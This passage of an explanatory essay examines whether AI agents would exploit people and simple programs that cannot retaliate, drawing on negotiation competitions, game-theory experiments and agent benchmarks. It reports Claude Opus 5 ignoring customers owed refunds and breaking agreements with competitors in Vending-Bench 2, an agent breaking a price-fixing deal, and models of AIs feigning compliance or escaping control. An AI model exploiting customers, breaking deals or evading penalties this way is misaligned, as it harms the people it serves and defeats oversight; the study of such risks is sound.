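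Hard bargaining can also fail when the other side can leave. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about a competition led by MIT researchers, describes more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by people from over 40 countries. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much. Agents designed to be warm consistently did better than cold ones.

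A warm agent could still try to exploit its opponent, however. Another successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned about the other side to "get every drop of value" from the deal. The aim was to learn an opponent's weaknesses by listening instead of provoking it. But a person wrote the instructions, and the agent's success doesn't show that it gave worse terms to the opponents who revealed the most.

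Instructions mattered less in Project Deal. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't sell significantly more items or buy at lower prices. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Part of the difference from the competition may be that its designers wrote their instructions to win, while Anthropic's volunteers gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes.

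### Customers and competitors of a simulated shop

An agent running a business can exploit several kinds of people, some better able to respond than others. In 2026, the business site Inc. Russia reported on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 over five attempts, a record for the test. It never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored complaints from those who were owed refunds.

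In a competitive version, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran neighbouring machines. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. After the others agreed, Sol broke the agreement by lowering its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin on each bottle from 65 cents to 64, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus retaliated the next day by matching the price. Sol then complained about Opus to the simulated management, which accepted such complaints but never acted on them.

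Opus broke 11 agreements with competitors in all, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. The models knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which ones, so they couldn't have chosen their victims by model name. They could still have learned from experience which competitors would retaliate, but the number of broken agreements isn't enough to show whether they did. It's also unclear whether the ignored refunds were targeted, meaning that Opus paid customers who could cause it trouble and ignored those who couldn't.

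The models also knew that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs treats the results as individual observations, not a firm basis for ranking the models' reliability. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson still thinks the results matter, because nobody has shown that current models distinguish a game from real life the way people do.

### When people exploit machines

People also exploit machines, at least in some countries. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments that tested this with participants recruited through Amazon's online labour market. Each participant played a single game against either another person or an AI agent. The AI made each choice as often as people did in the same game, so it was as cooperative as a human partner.

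The trust game here had only one round. The first player could end it immediately, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second player to choose the outcome. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player made this choice knowing that the first had cooperated.

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the earlier American participants. The table shows how often people cooperated.

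| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |

The Americans were more willing to take advantage of a cooperative AI than of a cooperative person, but not because they distrusted the AI. Among second players in the trust game, 83 percent had expected the AI to cooperate and 79 percent had expected a person to. Beating a machine wasn't their main aim either. In stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator finishes ahead of the other player but earns less than from mutual cooperation, and people cooperated almost as often with the AI as with a person.

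These games were one-off, so neither the human nor the AI partners could retaliate. The Americans therefore treated the AI worse because it was a machine, not because it was less able to retaliate. They treated a recognisable group differently, but this isn't targeting in the sense used here, because both kinds of partner were equally exploitable.

Guilt is a likelier explanation. In a further experiment, a player could keep four stars or split them evenly with a partner whose own choice had been purely kind. Forty-three percent of people shared when the partner was a person and 22 percent when it was an AI, and those who exploited the AI felt much less guilty than those who exploited a person. People may also have assumed that the AI's points were worth nothing, so Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution. These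 participants still exploited it, although people may care less about money for an institution than about money for a particular person.

The Japanese results fit the guilt explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan don't exploit machines more than they exploit other people. The evidence for a difference between the countries is good in the trust game but weaker in the prisoner's dilemma alone. Japanese second players also cooperated 10 percentage points less with the AI than with people. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. The experiments in both countries took place before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, the Japanese ones in the summer of 2021 and the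 American ones earlier.

Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that machines might learn from such treatment to cooperate less. In the trust game, the first player can get 30 points by ending the game immediately. Trusting the second player earns more on average if the chance of cooperation is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. An AI playing first would average about 24 points by trusting the American participants and about 39 by trusting the Japanese. A learner that maximized only its own points would therefore stop cooperating with the Americans and continue with the Japanese.

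A machine in a repeated game can also retaliate, but that hasn't always been enough to win people's cooperation. Karpus and colleagues (2021) cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues in which algorithms learned to cooperate with people, but only while the people believed they were playing another person. They also cite a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine. In a third study, by Whiting and colleagues (2021), a robot that talked and didn't hide that it was a robot achieved more efficient cooperation with people than people achieved among themselves, though people still cooperated with it less than with one another. Knowing that the partner is a machine can also make people more compliant, as it did for the students in Wang and colleagues' experiment who gave in to an extortionate program over 500 rounds.

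## Whether people can retaliate against AI agents

A designer who expects people to exploit a machine can program it to retaliate. People who deal with AI agents may have a harder time hitting back, and this possibility leads to an argument that the agents would come to prefer people as targets, along with simple software agents. It has four premises:

1. Exploiting a party that can't retaliate earns more than cooperating with it.
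2. Strategic AI agents can recognise such parties.
3. They act on what they recognise.
4. People and simple software agents can't retaliate.

### Who has argued for it, and who against

Nobody appears to have published all four premises as a single argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to keep deals only with parties who can tell a promise-keeper from a promise-breaker. They compare it to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats anyone who looks gullible. People can't read an AI's mind well enough to make that distinction, and they couldn't punish a superintelligence for breaking a promise. But the supplement addresses whether a deal made now would bind a future superintelligence,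 not which partners today's agents would choose.

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the mechanisms that make people cooperate, such as repeated dealings and reputation, may fail to protect them from AIs or even backfire. In lecture slides on reputation, Hendrycks (2024) writes that with advanced AI there is "no upside to reciprocating with humans". The website of his textbook, AI Safety Book, gives the more specific reason that people may take much longer than other AIs to return a favour.

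Retaliation can come too late to deter defection. Suppose a tit-for-tat player copies its partner's move from *n* rounds ago instead of the last one. A defection then gains the partner 2 points now and loses it 3 points *n* rounds later, so the threat of retaliation deters defection only if δⁿ is at least 2/3, where δ is the discount factor per round. At δ = 0.9, a player who takes three rounds to respond still deters defection, but one who takes four does not.

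Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the other side. He assumes a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants what they own, and argues that it might still hold back even if they couldn't punish it:

- If people can move to a rival AI, one that takes too much drives them away and loses future income.
- If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI takes only part of what they produce, because taking more would leave it less to take later.
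- If it has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay for them in advance.

This is an argument against catastrophe more than against exploitation. An AI that takes a share of everything people make is still exploiting them, and Thompson says people become worse off as their position weakens. But he qualifies the first premise, because an exploiter that depends on its victims' output loses by taking everything.

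### What retaliation requires

To retaliate, a victim has to notice the harm and have some way of making the exploiter worse off. Retaliation deters an exploiter only if the exploiter expects it.

Noticing exploitation can be the hardest part of retaliating against it. In Project Deal, people whose weaker agents got them worse prices rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Players in a prisoner's dilemma see the result of every round, but a shopper who sees one price has nothing to compare it with. An agent's expectation of retaliation can protect even people who would never retaliate, as long as the agent can't tell them from people who would.

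A fine, a lost sale or a bad review usually hurts the agent's owner. It changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent's goal or training reflects the loss, or if the owner corrects or replaces the agent in response.

Simple programs can deter defection if they have a rule for retaliating, as tit-for-tat and grim trigger do. A shopping program that accepts any price below a limit has no such rule, so it can't retaliate.

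### Defecting in return

The most direct evidence about people comes from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people at two British universities each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Participants knew when their partner was an AI. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the cooperator nothing. After each round, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

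Some participants couldn't talk to the AI, some chatted with it before each game, and some chatted with it before every round. A final group chatted with another person before every round. Anwar and Georgalos then estimated which mix of six rules best fitted the participants' moves.

| Estimated rule | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
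|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Unconditional cooperator | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punishes for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| *Rounds that followed a defection* | 47% | 16% | 16% | 29% |

The large shares for grim trigger are weak evidence that people punish AI severely, because GPT-5.2 almost never gave them a reason to. Without chat, it defected first in only 0.4 percent of the games in which cooperation broke down, which works out at about one game out of 378. The evidence for grim trigger therefore comes mostly from people who defected first and kept defecting after GPT-5.2 retaliated. When people had a defection to punish, they did so between 32 and 72 percent of the time, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds, compared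 with an average of 2.4 rounds for GPT-5.2 without chat.

The 40 percent figure for unconditional cooperators is just as uncertain, because with chat before every round, only 16 percent of rounds followed a defection. Many of these people may have been conditional cooperators whose partners never defected.

An exploiter would need to know whether a person was an unconditional cooperator or a grim trigger player. At these payoffs, constant defection earns an expected 185 points against an unconditional cooperator and 105 against a grim trigger player, compared with 150 for mutual cooperation. Without chat, the estimates imply about seven grim players for every unconditional cooperator, so constant defection against people who start by cooperating would earn less on average than mutual cooperation. With chat before every round, they imply about three unconditional cooperators for every grim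 player, so constant defection would earn more on average against those two types. GPT-5.2 still opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten in every version.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants carried out only half of their threats to punish, but their counts suggest that this result is mainly about the AI. It is based on 108 threats in games with chat before every round, and it combines both players' messages. People made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats in those games, so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of the 108. It is clearer that people seldom threaten an AI. About 11 percent of their messages before a game contained a threat, compared with fewer than 2 percent when they could chat before every round. People who chatted with each other made no threats.

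People may also hold back because of what they believe about a machine. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of a live auction against another person or one of two AI agents. Both bidders paid their final bid, but only the higher bidder won the 100-point prize. A player who has bid 95 against a leading bid of 100 loses 95 points by stopping but only 5 by winning with 105, so the bidding can climb past the value of the prize.

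Ferraz and Houf varied the description of the opponent separately from the opponent itself, without lying to anyone. The median closing price fell by 8.8 points when the description mentioned an AI trained to play optimally and rose by 6.7 points when it mentioned a human. A plain "AI" label had no detectable effect.

After reading about the optimising machine, people made about 0.7 fewer raises a round when they were ahead and 0.2 fewer when they were behind, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. The description made them less aggressive but didn't clearly make them less willing to answer a challenge. Ferraz and Houf treat this breakdown as exploratory, and a bid from behind may be an attempt to win the prize rather than to punish. Their AI agents also didn't learn during the auction, so no response could have taught them to behave differently.

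In both experiments, retaliation lowered the agent's own score. Outside a game, the nearest equivalent might be withholding payment, but the agent's owner would bear that loss.

### Walking away and damaging a reputation

Leaving requires only a better alternative, not proof of wrongdoing or a credible threat. When agents walked away from the ruthless one in the MIT-led negotiation competition, published in PNAS, that agent itself lost out, because it was competing to gain value.

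The negotiators that left were AI agents, which may be better at leaving than people are. According to GlobeNewswire, the overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to analyse its goals and set its walk-away point before each negotiation. It did this nearly 400 times, which a person couldn't realistically do. A person can leave a bad deal too, but only after recognising it as bad. Leaving also does little to punish an agent that never expected to meet the same customer again.

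A bad reputation can hurt such an agent with other customers, but only if they can identify it. An agent that can return under a new name escapes its bad reviews. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists standards for agent identity among the things still missing.

Losing customers hurts an agent's owner first, but ratings can also change the agent directly if its developer trains it on them. One person's bad rating may not protect anyone else, though, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings still gave harmful advice to users who rated it well.

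### Legal claims and other penalties

A customer can sue a company but not its software, so the owner bears the cost of a legal claim. A simple model in Thompson's article shows when a threat to punish an AI is credible. An AI either trades for what it wants or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI gains most from stealing without punishment, less from trading, and least from stealing and being punished. If people would lose less by punishing than they lost from the theft, they will punish, so the AI trades. Otherwise they won't, and the AI steals.

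Small harms can go unpunished even when the law forbids them. Suppose an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $5 each, and a complaint takes $20 worth of a customer's time. Nobody complains, and the agent's owner keeps $50,000. If the customers could bring a joint claim at a total cost of $20,000, they would gain by doing so, but someone first has to notice the pattern.

Some of the sanctions Thompson lists would restrict the AI itself, such as limiting its electricity or computing power, cutting off its internet access, or making it forfeit a bond posted for good behaviour. An individual customer can't impose any of these. Reid and colleagues find that even the organisation that deploys an agent loses control over the risks as the agent moves from internal systems to shared platforms and then to the open internet, where there is no central authority. They focus mostly on interactions between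 agents, but a person dealing with an unknown agent online has the same problem finding someone who can act.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that can comply with human wishes, openly pursue their own goals, pretend to comply, or escape human control. Harsher penalties don't always help, because AIs that succeed at pretending or escaping avoid them altogether, and AIs that comply are sometimes penalized by mistake.

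Suppose complying earns an AI 10 points, openly disobeying earns 13 and pretending to comply earns 9. Inspectors penalise half of the disobedient AIs and, by mistake, 10 percent of the compliant ones. Complying then beats disobeying only if the penalty is above 7.5 points, and beats pretending only if it is below 10. If inspectors wrongly penalise 15 percent of compliant AIs, the penalty would have to be both above about 8.6 and below about 6.7, so no penalty makes compliance the best choice.

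Shutting an AI down directly penalizes the AI, but ordinary customers can't do it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models human authorities who decide whether to trust a powerful AI or shut it down before it can attack, which would be pre-emption rather than retaliation. They do better to shut it down if the AI would gain from attacking. Otherwise they do better to trust it, because a shutdown would lose them the AI's benefits.

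### Sending a capable agent instead

People could also use their own agents to deal with other agents. Such an agent could compare far more offers than a person can, respond immediately, and follow a rule that other agents learn to expect. If it refuses an offer, the opposing agent loses the deal and that agent's owner loses the profit.

Language models can retaliate when provoked. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a test in which experimenters made an agent's opponent behave selfishly in round 6, and the agent responded in kind. When the opponent made amends in round 7, the agent cooperated again. The test staged only one betrayal, but GPT-5.2's long punishments in the British experiment also suggest that models retaliate.

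The price gap in Project Deal suggests that a delegate also needs to be roughly as capable as the agents it meets. GlobeNewswire reports that one of the high performers in the negotiation competition did well by tricking opposing agents into revealing private information. People don't share this weakness, so delegating can make a person exploitable in a new way.

Owners may also choose a delegate that can't retaliate. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a choice between an AI that can only cooperate and one that is free to defect, and assumes that everyone can observe the choice. The model covers a single encounter, but in a repeated game, everyone could recognise the first AI as an unconditional cooperator without probing it.

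Delegating can also change what people ask for. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites studies in which delegating encouraged helpful behaviour and others in which it encouraged dishonesty.

### Restraint that doesn't depend on fear

An agent might also spare people for reasons unrelated to retaliation. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 language-model agents into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. Each agent then split points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, which ranged from strongly favouring the first recipient to strongly favouring the second.

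When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents gave more to members of their own group. When the instructions described the other group as entirely human, this favouritism disappeared, and the agents chose splits close to the middle. Neither group could retaliate, so fear of punishment can't explain the difference. Wang, Gu and colleagues think the models learned group favouritism from human writing, along with a separate norm of treating people fairly that limits it.

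The restraint is fragile because it depends on the agent believing that the other party is human. The favouritism could return when agents weren't sure, or when their profile or memory contained false information, although the researchers found defences that reduced the latter risk.

Online, an agent often can't check whether it is dealing with a person. Someone who sends an AI delegate may lose this protection, because the other agent then sees only another AI. The experiment also didn't test whether agents would show the same restraint when it went against their own interests, since they were dividing points between others and had nothing to gain.

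### Fair offers only for those who would refuse unfair ones

Exploiting people who don't retaliate can also teach them to retaliate. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated an ultimatum game with 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. A proposer offers either half or a tenth of the money. Demanding receivers refuse a tenth, which leaves both sides with nothing, while accommodating receivers accept either offer. People tend to copy others in the same role who earn more.

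Song and colleagues added AI proposers that know in advance what each receiver will accept. These agents offer half to demanding receivers and a tenth to accommodating ones. Whatever its purpose, this is targeting, because a purely selfish proposer with the same knowledge would make the same offers.

AI proposers that offer less to accommodating receivers can still make the population fairer, because they give receivers a reason to be demanding. Suppose all the human proposers already offer half, and eight AI proposers also offer everyone half. Demanding and accommodating receivers then both average 50 percent of the money, so people can drift into accepting low offers. Once enough of them do, human proposers gain by making such offers. If the eight AI proposers discriminate instead, accommodating receivers average only 47 percent. People then copy the demanding receivers, and human proposers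 have to keep offering half to avoid refusals.

When people almost always copied whoever earned more, about eight discriminating proposers were enough to make fairness prevail in the long run. The same result required 58 AI receivers that refused every low offer, and AI proposers that were fair to everybody never achieved it on their own.

With eight discriminating AI proposers, however, demanding receivers earn more than accommodating ones in the model only when more than 68 of the 100 human proposers already offer half. If none do, demanding receivers average about 4 percent of the money and accommodating ones 10 percent, and it would take more than 25 AI proposers for the demanding receivers to earn more. The figure of eight describes a long-run average in which rare random changes sometimes move the whole population from one pattern to another, so it doesn't mean that eight AI proposers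 would quickly reform an unfair market.

Song and colleagues also varied the offers, the number of agents and how reliably people copied success. The discriminating proposers produced complete fairness in about half of these settings, compared with about 88 percent for AI agents with fixed fair rules. The comparison favors the fixed rules, because those tests could combine AI proposers with AI receivers. The discriminating agents also knew exactly what each receiver would accept, which no real agent does.

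Accommodating receivers lose out from the improvement until they learn to refuse. Everyone in the model can learn this, but a person or program that couldn't refuse would keep getting a tenth from these agents, however fair the rest of the market became.
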